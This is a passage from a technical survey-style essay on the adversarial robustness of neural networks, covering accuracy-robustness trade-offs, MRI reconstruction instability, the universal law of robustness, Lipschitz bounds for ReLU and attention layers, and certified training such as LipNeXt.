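For example, suppose the first feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Another 10,000 independent features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other. Each is nearly useless alone, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so a classifier that uses the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time. If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.06 toward the other class, that classifier's accuracy falls to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the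 time with or without the attack.

The shifted features look exactly like a typical sample from the other class. No classifier can use them to reach 99.9% accuracy and also withstand the attack, so this task is ill conditioned in the sense of step 4, and more data wouldn't help. *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) gives a variation in which the best possible classifier has 94.4% accuracy and a robust one has 88.0%, again with or without an attack.

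Yang and colleagues reply that the conflict requires a perturbation at least as large as the gap between the class means, which is 0.06 in the example above. The usual attacks on images use perturbations much smaller than the measured separation, so they conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

I don't think the measurements are enough to support that conclusion. In the example with 10,000 features, even the closest of a billion pairs of samples from opposite classes almost always differs by more than 4 in at least one feature. By Yang and colleagues' measurement, the classes would appear more than 60 times as far apart as the attack size, although the task is ill conditioned by construction. Finite samples in many dimensions tend to be far apart whatever their labels. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) notes that random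 points on a high-dimensional sphere are so far apart that a smooth function can fit any labels. The measured separation therefore shows that an insensitive function can fit the pictures in the data set, but that function may be wrong about new pictures.

Yang and colleagues' training experiments point to the same difficulty. On CIFAR-10, an ordinarily trained network labelled 93.8% of test pictures correctly, but none under attack. *Adversarial training*, which trains the network on pictures perturbed to fool it, gave 83.5% accuracy without an attack and 43.5% with one. The same network was about 93% accurate under attack on its training pictures, so it was much less robust on new pictures. The accuracies under attack were measured with a ten-step attack, and a stronger one might lower them.

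Part of the conflict between accuracy and robustness came from the training method. On SVHN, Yang and colleagues combined TRADES, a method that penalises output changes near each training picture, with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Adding dropout raised accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and it stresses the amount of training data.

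Human performance is better evidence that ordinary image labelling is well conditioned. When a change is too faint to see, a careful person gives the original and altered pictures the same label, and the label is usually right. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) also describes the puzzle as instability on tasks that a human or another network can do accurately and stably. This evidence covers only tasks that people do well and changes they can't perceive.

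Two papers from 2026 shift the dispute to what training rewards. According to *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026), training for accuracy on a fixed distribution rewards every useful correlation, including shortcuts that fail elsewhere, while robustness requires ignoring those shortcuts. A robust classifier therefore loses some accuracy on the original distribution, but the lost accuracy depended on the shortcuts continuing to work.

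*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) points out that when the model is badly chosen, more training can even lower its accuracy under perturbation. Suppose a perturbation flips 60% of a two-class model's answers, right and wrong alike. If the model's ordinary accuracy is 90%, its accuracy falls to 42%, because 40% of its right answers stay right and 60% of its wrong ones become right. If its ordinary accuracy is 99%, its accuracy falls to about 40%.

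### Medical images, where a classical method does the same job

Image reconstruction tests the network more directly. An MRI scanner records measurements $y = Ax$ of an image $x$, usually with far fewer measurements than pixels, and a program has to recover $x$. The ideal output can change continuously, so a forced jump between labels can't explain the network's sensitivity. Some classical programs solve the same problem by looking for an image with a simple structure.

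Antun and colleagues tested six reconstruction networks. They searched for small perturbations that changed a network's output as much as possible, then ran a classical method on the same perturbed data to check that the problem was not ill conditioned. With Deep MRI, an invisible perturbation produced artefacts that a doctor could mistake for anatomy, but it did not affect the classical method. With AUTOMAP, a small heart symbol in a brain image disappeared as the perturbation grew.

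Networks that were stable under one kind of change often failed under another. Deep MRI preserved letters and card symbols that were not in its training data, whereas Ell 50, a network trained only on ellipses, lost them completely. Several networks also produced worse images when given more measurements.

The classical method's success is direct evidence for step 2, at least near those images. But Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020) objected in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks* that Antun and colleagues had designed their perturbations only against the networks. Genzel and colleagues searched separately for the worst perturbations for a classical method and for more than 25 networks. In every scenario, they found networks at least as robust as the classical method. They also found that training on noiseless measurements was one source of instability, and that adding random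 noise during training was an effective remedy. The review *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI* reports that Darestani and colleagues also found classical methods sensitive to small perturbations.

Training with noise has its own drawback. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2021), in *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, trained a network on noisy measurements of ellipses. The network withstood worst-case perturbations but almost entirely washed out a detail of a kind missing from the training set.

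The reconstruction problem itself can also be ill conditioned. Suppose that two plausible images are a distance 1 apart, but their measurements differ by only 0.001. A method that recovers each image to within 0.1 must produce outputs at least 0.8 apart, so its Lipschitz constant is at least $0.8/0.001 = 800$. This bound applies to any function that recovers both images this accurately, whatever its architecture. Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) use this argument in *The troublesome kernel* to explain why networks become unstable when they recover details that the scanner barely registers.

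*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) derives from this a minimum error that doesn't depend on the network. The *feasible set* for given measurements contains every plausible image that could have produced them, within the noise. If the two most distant images in the set are $D$ apart, any single reconstruction is at least $D/2$ from one of them, and that one could be the true image. If one image contains a lesion and the other doesn't, the measurements aren't enough to determine which is right.

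To estimate $D$, Iagaru and colleagues search a data set for images that agree with the measurements and take the largest distance between any two. If the data set is small, the estimate can be too low. They also prove that, for any size up to $D/2$, a method whose output hardly changes under noise must insert false details of that size when reconstructing some image. Training with noise therefore can't guarantee protection against such hallucinations. For a linear scanner, $D$ is a better measure of the task than the condition number of $A$, because $D$ takes into account which images are plausible.

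### Stable networks that training misses

Bastounis and colleagues proved that for some classification tasks, every network of a fixed size is either inaccurate or unstable, even though a stable and accurate network of a different size exists. Their construction divides a line into bands with alternating labels 0 and 1. The bands get narrower toward zero, and each contains a data point. Points labelled 1 also have a tiny second coordinate $\delta$, while points labelled 0 have a second coordinate of 0.

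A small network can fit all the points by dividing the second coordinate by $\delta$. It then classifies both the training and test data correctly, but it amplifies changes in that coordinate by a factor of $1/\delta$. Erasing $\delta$ makes it fail, even though the correct label depends only on the band. Learning the hundreds of alternating bands instead would take a larger network. With one hidden layer of ten ReLU units, the small network's output along the line has at most eleven straight pieces, and each piece can cross the decision threshold only once.

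The theorem covers every network of the given size, however anyone trains it, so adversarial training can make such a network more stable only by making it less accurate. A single perturbation, as short as we like and confined to two coordinates, makes the network fail on at least $q$ of the data points. This happens with probability above $1-p$ if the combined number of training and validation examples is at least

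$$C\max\left\{p^{-3},\ \big[q\,(N_1+1)\cdots(N_{L-1}+1)\big]^{3/2}\right\},$$

where the $N_i$ are the widths of the hidden layers and $C$ is a constant.

For a network with ten hidden layers of 100 units and $q = 1$, this condition requires about $10^{30}$ times $C$ examples. The theorem's stable network also has a very small guaranteed radius, which shrinks with the fourth power of the number of examples, so ten times as much data makes the radius 10,000 times smaller. So although the theorem proves that step 3 can fail for networks of a fixed size, it doesn't explain why the image classifiers in use are brittle.

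Making the network larger doesn't always help, because a network can exist that no algorithm can compute. Colbrook and colleagues proved this for problems of recovering an image from too few measurements, with condition numbers of at most 1. The training algorithm gets only approximate data, but to any accuracy it needs. For every $K > 2$ there are problems where no algorithm, even a randomised one, can produce a network correct to $K$ digits with probability above one half. Some algorithm can reach $K-1$ digits, but only with arbitrarily many training examples, and another can reach $K-2$ digits with a fixed number.

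The impossibility result also holds at the first digit. *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* tests two kinds of network on problems of this type. In the version where even the first digit should be impossible to compute, their errors were about 0.30 and 0.26. In the version with the limit at six digits, they were about 0.000003 and 0.0000015, so a computability barrier can be very small in practice.

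Colbrook and colleagues also give conditions under which an algorithm succeeds. Roughly, no two images with the assumed simple structure may produce nearly the same measurements, which rules out the earlier pair. Under these conditions, their algorithm computes networks called FIRENETs, whose error stays proportional to the measurement noise. The number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required.

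### How large a stable network must be

Bubeck and Sellke proved a lower bound that relates sensitivity to size. Suppose a function with $p$ adjustable parameters fits $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, and the labels contain random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If its mean squared error on the examples is at most $\sigma^2 - \epsilon$, then with high probability, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

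$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

The bound rests on three assumptions. The function must depend smoothly on its parameters, which can't be astronomically large. The labels must be noisy, and the function must fit part of that noise. The inputs must satisfy *isoperimetry*, which means any function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant over most of the distribution. High-dimensional Gaussian distributions and spheres satisfy it, and the full theorem also allows mixtures of a moderate number of such distributions.

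The proof starts with one function with Lipschitz constant $L$ and random labels of +1 or −1. Isoperimetry makes the function nearly constant on most inputs, so it can't easily match both labels, and its chance of fitting all $n$ examples is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A family with $p$ parameters contains roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about $e^{p - nd/L^2}$, which is tiny unless $L^2$ is at least about $nd/p$.

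MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so $nd$ is about 47 million. With $p$ parameters, $\sqrt{nd/p}$ is 10 when $p$ is 470,000 and 1 when $p$ is 47 million. If the noise variance is 0.25 and the training error is 0.05, $\epsilon/\sigma = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4$, and multiplying by this factor lowers the 10 to 4. For inputs of length about 1, as here, a smooth fit therefore needs about $d$ times as many parameters as a fit of any kind. Bubeck and Sellke show that about $nd$ parameters are also enough in typical cases, by adding up one smooth bump for each example.

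They also compare the bound with real networks, though they call the comparison highly speculative. Images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, so they replace MNIST's 784 pixels with an effective dimension between 15 and 150 and predict that a robust MNIST network needs $10^6$ to $10^7$ parameters. In the experiments they cite, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at around 3 million. For ImageNet, they predict $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters, while the robustly trained networks of 2021 had $10^8$ to $10^9$.

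A large network can still be brittle, because the bound gives a size that is necessary but may not be sufficient. The bound may not apply to a small network if training stops before the network fits the noise. The bound also concerns the largest slope anywhere in the input space, which may occur far from any real picture.

Bubeck and Sellke showed that the law's limit on parameter size is necessary for three-layer networks, but left open whether it is necessary for two-layer networks. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses the two-layer case. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to functions with several outputs and examples that depend on one another, among other cases. It also restates the original law with explicit constants, under the condition $n\epsilon^2 \ge 4096\log(16/\delta)$, where $\delta$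 is the allowed probability of failure. For $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 99% confidence, this condition requires about three million examples, or fifty times the MNIST training set.

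## Lipschitz constants: bounds, measurements and enforcement

Bubeck and Sellke's law limits how small a network's Lipschitz constant can be, but it doesn't give the constant of any particular network. An upper bound on that constant is easy to compute. ReLU never enlarges a perturbation, so for a network with weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_K$, multiplying their spectral norms gives

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \le \|W_1\|\,\|W_2\|\cdots\|W_K\|.$$

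This *product bound* is exact only if the perturbation reaches every layer in the direction which that layer stretches most, which rarely happens. Suppose ten layers alternate between the diagonal matrices diag(2, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 2), with ReLU after each. Every layer has spectral norm 2, so the bound is $2^{10} = 1024$. But each pair of layers doubles each coordinate once and halves it once, so the network returns any positive input unchanged, and its true constant is 1.

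The excess grows exponentially with depth. A bound that is too high by a factor of two at each of 50 layers is too high by a factor of about $10^{15}$ overall. The product also includes ReLU units that are off at a given input, even though those units pass on no perturbation.

Computing the exact constant is much harder, because a network with $n$ ReLU units can have up to $2^n$ on/off patterns, each with its own Jacobian. Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size.

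Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, list convex relaxations among the main ways to get a tighter estimate. The best known of these use *semidefinite programming*, which is optimisation over matrices with no negative eigenvalues. Take any two inputs, and let $\Delta z_i$ and $\Delta a_i$ be the resulting differences in what ReLU unit $i$ receives and returns. The slope of ReLU is between 0 and 1, so $\Delta a_i(\Delta z_i - \Delta a_i)$ is never negative. Now look for multipliers $\lambda_i \ge 0$ such that

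$$L^2\|\Delta x\|^2 - \|\Delta y\|^2 \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i\,\Delta a_i(\Delta z_i - \Delta a_i)$$

for all values of $\Delta x$ and the $\Delta a_i$. The right side can't be negative for a real pair of inputs, so $\|\Delta y\| \le L\|\Delta x\|$, and $L$ is a valid bound. Each $\Delta z_i$ is a linear combination of differences from the layer before, so the left side minus the right is a quadratic form, and the inequality holds exactly when the matrix of that form has no negative eigenvalue. A solver then searches for the multipliers that allow the smallest $L$. For the ten alternating layers, this gives exactly 1.

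The matrix has one row and one column for each input and hidden unit. For Beerens and Higham's digit network that is 884 rows, which is manageable. A typical ImageNet picture has 150,528 input values, so the inputs alone would give a matrix with more than 22 billion entries.

### What the measurements show

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, bounded the Lipschitz constant from above and below. The product bound gives the upper limit, and the largest Jacobian norm over the training images gives the lower one. They did not use tight estimates, which require so much computation that they are limited to small data sets such as MNIST or, at most, CIFAR-10.

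Evaluating the Jacobian at all 1.2 million ImageNet training images would take almost as much computation as training the network, so Khromov and Singh used 200,000 of them to compute the lower bound for ResNet50, a standard 50-layer classifier. The upper bound exceeded the largest measured norm by about 40 orders of magnitude. It was already around $10^{27}$ before training.

The true constant could be anywhere in that range, so Khromov and Singh checked whether the network was much steeper in some places than the lower limit indicated. In a toy problem with three classes in a plane, the largest Jacobian norm at a training point was 135.8. A dense search over a million points found 144.2, while the product bound was 389.1. The network was steepest near the decision boundaries, which were close to the training points. For a smaller ImageNet network, ResNet18, they took the 1,000 pictures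 with the largest Jacobian norms and blended them in a million ways. The norms at the blends were larger than at ordinary pictures, but by less than a factor of two. On CIFAR-10, adversarially perturbed pictures also raised the lower limit only slightly.

These checks make it very unlikely that slopes near real pictures are anywhere close to the product bound. They don't establish the global constant, because blending photographs is not a way of searching for the steepest input, and missing even one steep region could invalidate a guarantee.

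The measured norm and the product bound both grow during training. In a fully connected network with 256 units per hidden layer, the measured norm rose 63-fold and the product bound 66-fold from their initial values. With 65,536 units per layer, they rose 40-fold and 10-fold. Khromov and Singh found similar growth with a squared-error loss, so the usual classification loss is probably not the only cause, although larger weights can keep lowering that loss even after every label is right. Part of the growth may only reflect larger logits, since scaling up every logit raises the Lipschitz constant without making any label easier to change.

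As networks trained on the same data get wider, their test error often falls, rises to a peak and then falls again, a pattern called *double descent*. The peak is near the *interpolation threshold*, the smallest size at which the network can fit all its training labels. Khromov and Singh found that the measured norm and the product bound follow the same pattern in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100. In *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023) independently found the pattern in the root-mean-square Jacobian norm over the training images, using vision transformers and two families of convolutional networks. They trained the convolutional networks with up to 20% of the labels randomised.

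A network at the threshold has just enough capacity to fit the data, including any wrong labels, and its output has to change sharply to do so. A wider network can fit the same points more smoothly, in line with Bubeck and Sellke's bound. Khromov and Singh also varied the share of random labels at a fixed width. The measured norm rose as long as the network could fit the noise and fell once it couldn't, presumably because a network that doesn't fit the labels can predict nearly the same thing everywhere. So a small Lipschitz constant can also be a sign that a network has learned very little.

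Gamba and colleagues connect sensitivity to inputs with sensitivity to weights. Let $g$ be the gradient of one logit with respect to the first layer's output $W_1x + b$. The gradient with respect to the input is then $W_1^{\mathsf T}g$, and the gradient with respect to the weights is $g\,x^{\mathsf T}$, which has length $\|g\|\,\|x\|$. It follows that

$$\|\nabla_x f\| \;\le\; \frac{\|W_1\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_{W_1} f\|.$$

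If small changes to the first layer's weights barely move the logit, small changes to the input can't move it much either, unless $\|W_1\|$ is large. In the experiments, the average curvature of the loss with respect to the weights and the loss's sensitivity to the input both peaked near the interpolation threshold. But these are correlations across network sizes, and the experiments compared the norms with test error on ordinary images, not with accuracy under attack.

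### Why attention has no global constant

Khromov and Singh could give only the lower limit for a vision transformer, because transformers use *attention*, which has no global Lipschitz constant. An attention layer computes a score for each pair of tokens by multiplying their vectors together, with learned weight matrices in between. Softmax turns each token's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the layer replaces the token's vector with the weighted average of all the tokens' vectors, multiplied by another learned matrix.

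Two tokens with one number each are enough to show the problem. Let all the learned weights be 1, and let the tokens be $x_1$ and $x_2 = t$. The first token's scores are $x_1^2$ and $x_1 t$, and its output is

$$p\,x_1 + (1-p)\,t, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x_1(x_1-t)}}.$$

At $x_1 = 0$ the two weights are equal, and the slope of the output with respect to $x_1$ is $\tfrac12 + t^2/4$. This is 25.5 when $t = 10$ and about 2,500 when $t = 100$. Since $t$ has no upper limit, no Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs.

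Softmax does not amplify perturbations, since its Lipschitz constant is only 1/2. Its Jacobian is $\mathrm{diag}(s) - ss^{\mathsf T}$, where $s$ is the vector of weights, and the absolute values in row $i$ add up to $2s_i(1-s_i)$, which is at most 1/2. The matrix is symmetric, so its columns have the same bound, and together the row and column bounds imply a spectral norm of at most 1/2. Nair proved that the constant 1/2 holds in every $p$-norm. Some inputs nearly reach the bound. With two scores of 0 and eight of −20, a tiny step in the worst direction changes the output by 0.49999995 times the size of the step. Many earlier papers used a constant of 1, so their bounds for networks containing softmax were at least twice as large as necessary.

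The slope in the example is unbounded because it contains a factor of $t^2$. A change in $x_1$ changes the scores by an amount proportional to $t$, and the resulting shift in the weights moves the output between values that are $t$ apart, which contributes the second factor of $t$.

On a bounded region the constant is finite, and Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derived a bound on the Jacobian at a given input:

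$$\|J\| \le \|W_V\|\Big(\|P\| + 2\,\|X\|^2\,\|A\|\,\max_i\|M_i\|\Big).$$

Here $X$ contains the token vectors, $A$ is the matrix used to compute the scores, $W_V$ is the final learned matrix, $P$ contains the attention weights and $M_i$ is the softmax Jacobian for token $i$. In the two-token example with $t = 10$, the bound is about 101 and the true norm is about 25.5. An earlier bound that uses only the sizes of the inputs and weights is about 520.

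The new part is $\|M_i\|$, which depends on how a token distributes its attention. Yudin and colleagues prove that $\|M_i\|$ is at most $p_1(1 - p_1 + p_2)$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the token's two largest attention weights. If only two weights are nonzero, this bound is the same $2p(1-p)$ as for a softmax over two classes, so it is largest at an even split and close to zero when one weight is close to 1. The bound is also just 0.01 when the token spreads its attention evenly over a hundred others. So attention can be most sensitive when a token splits its attention almost evenly between two tokens.

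Yudin and colleagues also turned the bound into a training penalty that discourages such near-ties. The penalty improved the robustness of vision transformers on CIFAR and on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. A strong penalty could hinder the training of an attention layer's scores, because their gradients pass through the same matrices $M_i$ and vanish if the matrices do.

### Do well-conditioned weights make a network robust?

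The product bound uses the norms of the weight matrices. Some researchers have instead used their condition numbers, which measure the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value. The matrix 100$I$ has a condition number of 1 although it multiplies every vector by 100, while diag(1, 0.001) has a condition number of 1,000 and never enlarges a perturbation. A robust classifier may even need ill-conditioned weights, since shrinking the directions that don't matter for the label reduces its sensitivity to changes in them.

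The idea that ill-conditioned weights cause adversarial examples goes back at least to Singh, Sinha and Krishnamurthy's *Neural Networks in Adversarial Setting and Ill-Conditioned Weight Space* (2018). They added a penalty that pushes each weight matrix towards an *orthogonal* one, which preserves the length of every vector and so has a condition number of 1. On MNIST, the penalty lowered the largest condition number in a convolutional network from 17.6 to 3.7. Accuracy under a one-step attack that changed each pixel by up to 0.1 rose from 79% to 88%.

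In their other results, however, the two most robust networks had larger condition numbers than the ordinary network. Adversarial training raised the largest condition number to 121.8, but it also raised accuracy from 2% to 87% under a stronger attack, with changes of up to 0.3. The penalty alone gave only 3% accuracy. Combining the two gave 98% accuracy and a condition number of 23.5, which was still higher than the ordinary network's.

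That last figure is suspicious, because the same network was only 97% accurate when the attack was limited to 0.1. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.3 can also make any change allowed under the 0.1 limit, so accuracy under the worst perturbation can't rise with the limit. The one-step attack must have missed perturbations that worked.

Savostianova, Zangrando and colleagues (2023) gave the idea a firmer basis in *Robust Low-Rank Training via Approximate Orthonormal Constraints*. They showed that a network's relative condition number is at most the product of its weight matrices' condition numbers and a factor for each activation function. They then trained compressed networks while keeping each matrix's nonzero singular values within a narrow band. The accuracies on CIFAR-10 under a one-step attack of size 0.006 were as follows.

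| Training method | Condition number of each weight matrix | Parameters removed | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unconstrained | None | 90.9% | 46.4% |
| Cayley SGD | 1 | None | 89.7% | 45.1% |
| Projected SGD | 1 | None | 85.8% | 41.2% |
| Compressed | 1 | Half | 91.3% | 41.6% |
| Compressed | At most 1.1 | Half | 91.2% | 52.1% |
| Compressed | At most 1.5 | Half | 90.0% | 48.8% |

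The three networks with perfectly conditioned weights all did worse under attack than the ordinary network, so conditioning doesn't determine robustness. The clear improvement came from allowing condition numbers slightly above 1, and it disappeared when Savostianova and colleagues removed 80% of the parameters. On MNIST, however, perfect conditioning helped with two of the three methods. Compressed networks with no constraint on their singular values generally did badly under attack, so extreme ill-conditioning may well be harmful, but below some level the condition number doesn't predict robustness well.

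The theory also has a gap, because the relative condition number of the whole network can be huge even if every weight matrix has a condition number of 1, the lowest possible. Savostianova and colleagues define the condition number of a compressed matrix by its nonzero singular values, so diag(1, 0) has a condition number of 1. But at the input (0.001, 1), this matrix returns (0.001, 0), so adding 0.001 to the first coordinate doubles the output while changing the input by only 0.1%. ReLU amplifies relative changes in the same way when most of the entries it receives are negative.

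### From a constant to a guaranteed radius

A Lipschitz constant does lead to a guarantee when we combine it with the margin. If the logits have constant $L$, a perturbation $\delta$ moves the vector of logits by some $\Delta$ with $\|\Delta\| \le L\|\delta\|$. The gap between the top logit and any rival changes by the difference of two entries of $\Delta$. That difference is largest for a given length when one entry is $\|\Delta\|/\sqrt2$ and the other is $-\|\Delta\|/\sqrt2$, which makes it $\sqrt2\,\|\Delta\|$. The label therefore can't change as long as

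$$\|\delta\| < \frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

A margin of 0.5 and a Lipschitz constant of 1 give a radius of $0.5/1.414 = 0.354$. Like the margin's condition number $\kappa_m$, the radius doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. The radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest wrong label, and an attack gives an upper bound.

The margin alone does not show how robust a network is. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) compares two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network has a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of size about 0.07 can erase it. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a margin of only 0.34, yet its prediction is guaranteed not to change within a radius of about 0.24.

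*Randomized smoothing* gives a similar guarantee for any existing classifier, whatever its Lipschitz constant. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input and returns the most common label. If the top two labels have probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ under the noise, the label is safe within

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Psi^{-1}(p_A) - \Psi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Psi^{-1}$ converts a probability to the matching point on the standard normal curve. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.64. As Brau and colleagues explain, this is a Lipschitz bound too, because averaging over noise makes $\Psi^{-1}$ of each probability change by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance. The disadvantages are that each prediction takes many runs of the network, and that the guarantee holds only with a certain confidence because the probabilities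 are estimates.

### Training networks with a fixed constant

The other approach is to build the network so that the product bound is small and nearly exact. If every weight matrix is orthogonal, no layer increases distances, and the whole network has a constant of at most 1. Some researchers, including Singh and colleagues, have used a penalty, but this only brings the matrices close to orthogonal. Many newer methods train a matrix of free parameters $\theta$ and convert it to an orthogonal weight matrix with a formula that works for any $\theta$, such as $\exp(\theta - \theta^{\mathsf T})$.

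Requiring a Lipschitz constant of 1 excludes no classifier in principle, because dividing any network's logits by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with constant 1 and the same labels. But the rescaled network usually has tiny margins. Training therefore has to produce wide margins, for instance with a loss that keeps penalising a correctly labelled image until its guaranteed radius reaches a target. This requirement and the restricted choice of layers reduce accuracy.

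The usual score is *certified accuracy*, the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly and whose guaranteed radius is at least a stated size. The best recent results come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). Its network keeps its matrices orthogonal by multiplying them by an orthogonal matrix at each training step. It replaces ordinary convolutions with shifts that move some of the channels sideways, up or down by one position. Hu and colleagues prove that a one-channel filter preserves all distances only if it has a single nonzero entry of 1 or −1, so such a filter can only shift its input and possibly change the sign. The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet (Lai and colleagues, 2025).

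| Network | Pictures | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, 68 million parameters | CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million | CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| BRONet, 68 million | CIFAR-10 | 0.424 | 87.2% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million | CIFAR-10 | 0.424 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| BRONet, 86 million | ImageNet | 0.141 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
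| LipNeXt, 2 billion | ImageNet | 0.141 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion, trained for a larger radius | ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, enforcing a Lipschitz bound now barely reduces ordinary accuracy. Yang and colleagues' ordinarily trained network was about one percentage point more accurate than the larger LipNeXt. However, both CIFAR-10 networks in the table also trained on pictures from an image generator. Without those pictures, a LipNeXt with 256 million parameters had an ordinary accuracy of 85.0% and a certified accuracy of 73.2% at the smaller radius.

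ImageNet is much harder. An ordinary ResNet50, with about 25 million parameters, correctly labels roughly 76% of the test pictures, 19 percentage points more than a LipNeXt about 80 times its size. Training LipNeXt for the larger radius lowers its accuracy by another 16 points. Size does seem to help. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised its ordinary accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and its certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

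The radii are also small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a perturbation of length 0.141 spread evenly over them changes each by about 0.0025, less than one of the 255 brightness steps. The usual attack on CIFAR-10 changes each value by up to 0.031, giving a perturbation of length up to 1.7. Such attacks are far outside the guarantee, although the network may still resist some of them.

Errors in the program that computes a guarantee can also make the guarantee wrong. The power method, a common way to find a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives too small a constant and therefore too large a radius. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues exploited flaws in one published certifier to make it certify 98.42% of MNIST test images as safe at a radius of 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that distance.

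Lipschitz-constrained transformers are much further behind their unconstrained counterparts. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained language models with modified attention and limited the spectral norm of every weight matrix throughout training. A model with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 10 predicted 21.2% of next tokens correctly on internet text, while an unconstrained model reached 39.4%. To match the unconstrained model, they had to loosen the limits until the bound reached $10^{264}$.

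The bound of $10^{264}$ is useless as a guarantee, but the model was far from that worst case. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained model. In a small image classifier without attention, Newhouse and colleagues lowered the bound from 7,619 to 15.2 with no loss of accuracy, and the constrained version withstood attacks better. Both versions were only 45% accurate on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, so the comparison may not carry over to more accurate networks.

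Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. For text, a radius in embedding space would also be hard to interpret, because users change whole tokens. Brau and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that instead bounds how much each layer's output can change when the text is edited. A single run of the model then certifies how many insertions, deletions or substitutions can be made without changing the label.

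## Predicting which inputs will fail from local sensitivity

A guaranteed radius is usually much shorter than the distance at which a network fails. A forecast is easier to make than a guarantee because it can be useful even if it is occasionally wrong. Researchers have hoped to use a number computed at one input to rank a network's inputs from most to least fragile, rank different networks, or even find the distance to the nearest failure.

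These claims need different evidence. An estimate that is always three times too large still ranks inputs correctly. If it is three times too large for one network and ten times too large for another, it can rank each network's inputs correctly but put the networks in the wrong order. A constant that is the same at every input can't rank inputs, though it may rank networks.

A network's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer, can also predict which inputs will fail. Sensitivity measures take more computation, so they are worth using only if they predict failures better than confidence does.

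### The margin divided by the slope

The margin's condition number has already supplied a candidate. To first order, the distance to the nearest wrong label is the margin divided by its slope, taking the smallest such ratio over all rival classes:

$$\hat d(x) = \min_j \frac{m_j(x)}{\|\nabla m_j(x)\|},$$

where $m_j(x)$ is the top logit minus the logit of class $j$.

The estimated distance to a wrong label is the margin divided by the slope, so both matter. Suppose one image has a margin of 12 and a slope of 6, and another has a margin of 0.02 and a slope of 0.1. The first is 60 times as sensitive, but its estimated distance to a wrong label is 2, compared with 0.2 for the second. A sensitive input can therefore be safer than an insensitive one if its margin is wide enough.

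A lower-ranked class can have a closer decision boundary than the runner-up. If the runner-up's score is 2 behind and the gap has a slope of 4, its boundary is about 0.5 away. If a third class is 3 behind and the gap has a slope of 10, its boundary is only about 0.3 away. Beerens and Higham's condition number used neither the margin nor the choice of rival class, and it correlated only weakly with perturbation size.

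### Ties and ill-posed problems

The estimate uses the margin because the label itself has no useful derivative. Wherever one logit is strictly highest, a small enough change to the input does not change the label, so the label's sensitivity is zero. At a tie the label jumps, so its sensitivity is infinite. An input very close to a tie therefore has the same zero sensitivity as one far from it, even though a rounding error might change its label.

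Numerical analysts call a problem *ill-posed* if its condition number is infinite. James Demmel showed in *On Condition Numbers and the Distance to the Nearest Ill-Posed Problem* (1987) that for many standard problems, the distance to the nearest ill-posed one is roughly proportional to the reciprocal of the condition number. One case is the matrix fact given earlier, that the reciprocal is the relative distance to the nearest matrix with no inverse. For these problems, a large condition number therefore means that an ill-posed problem is close by.

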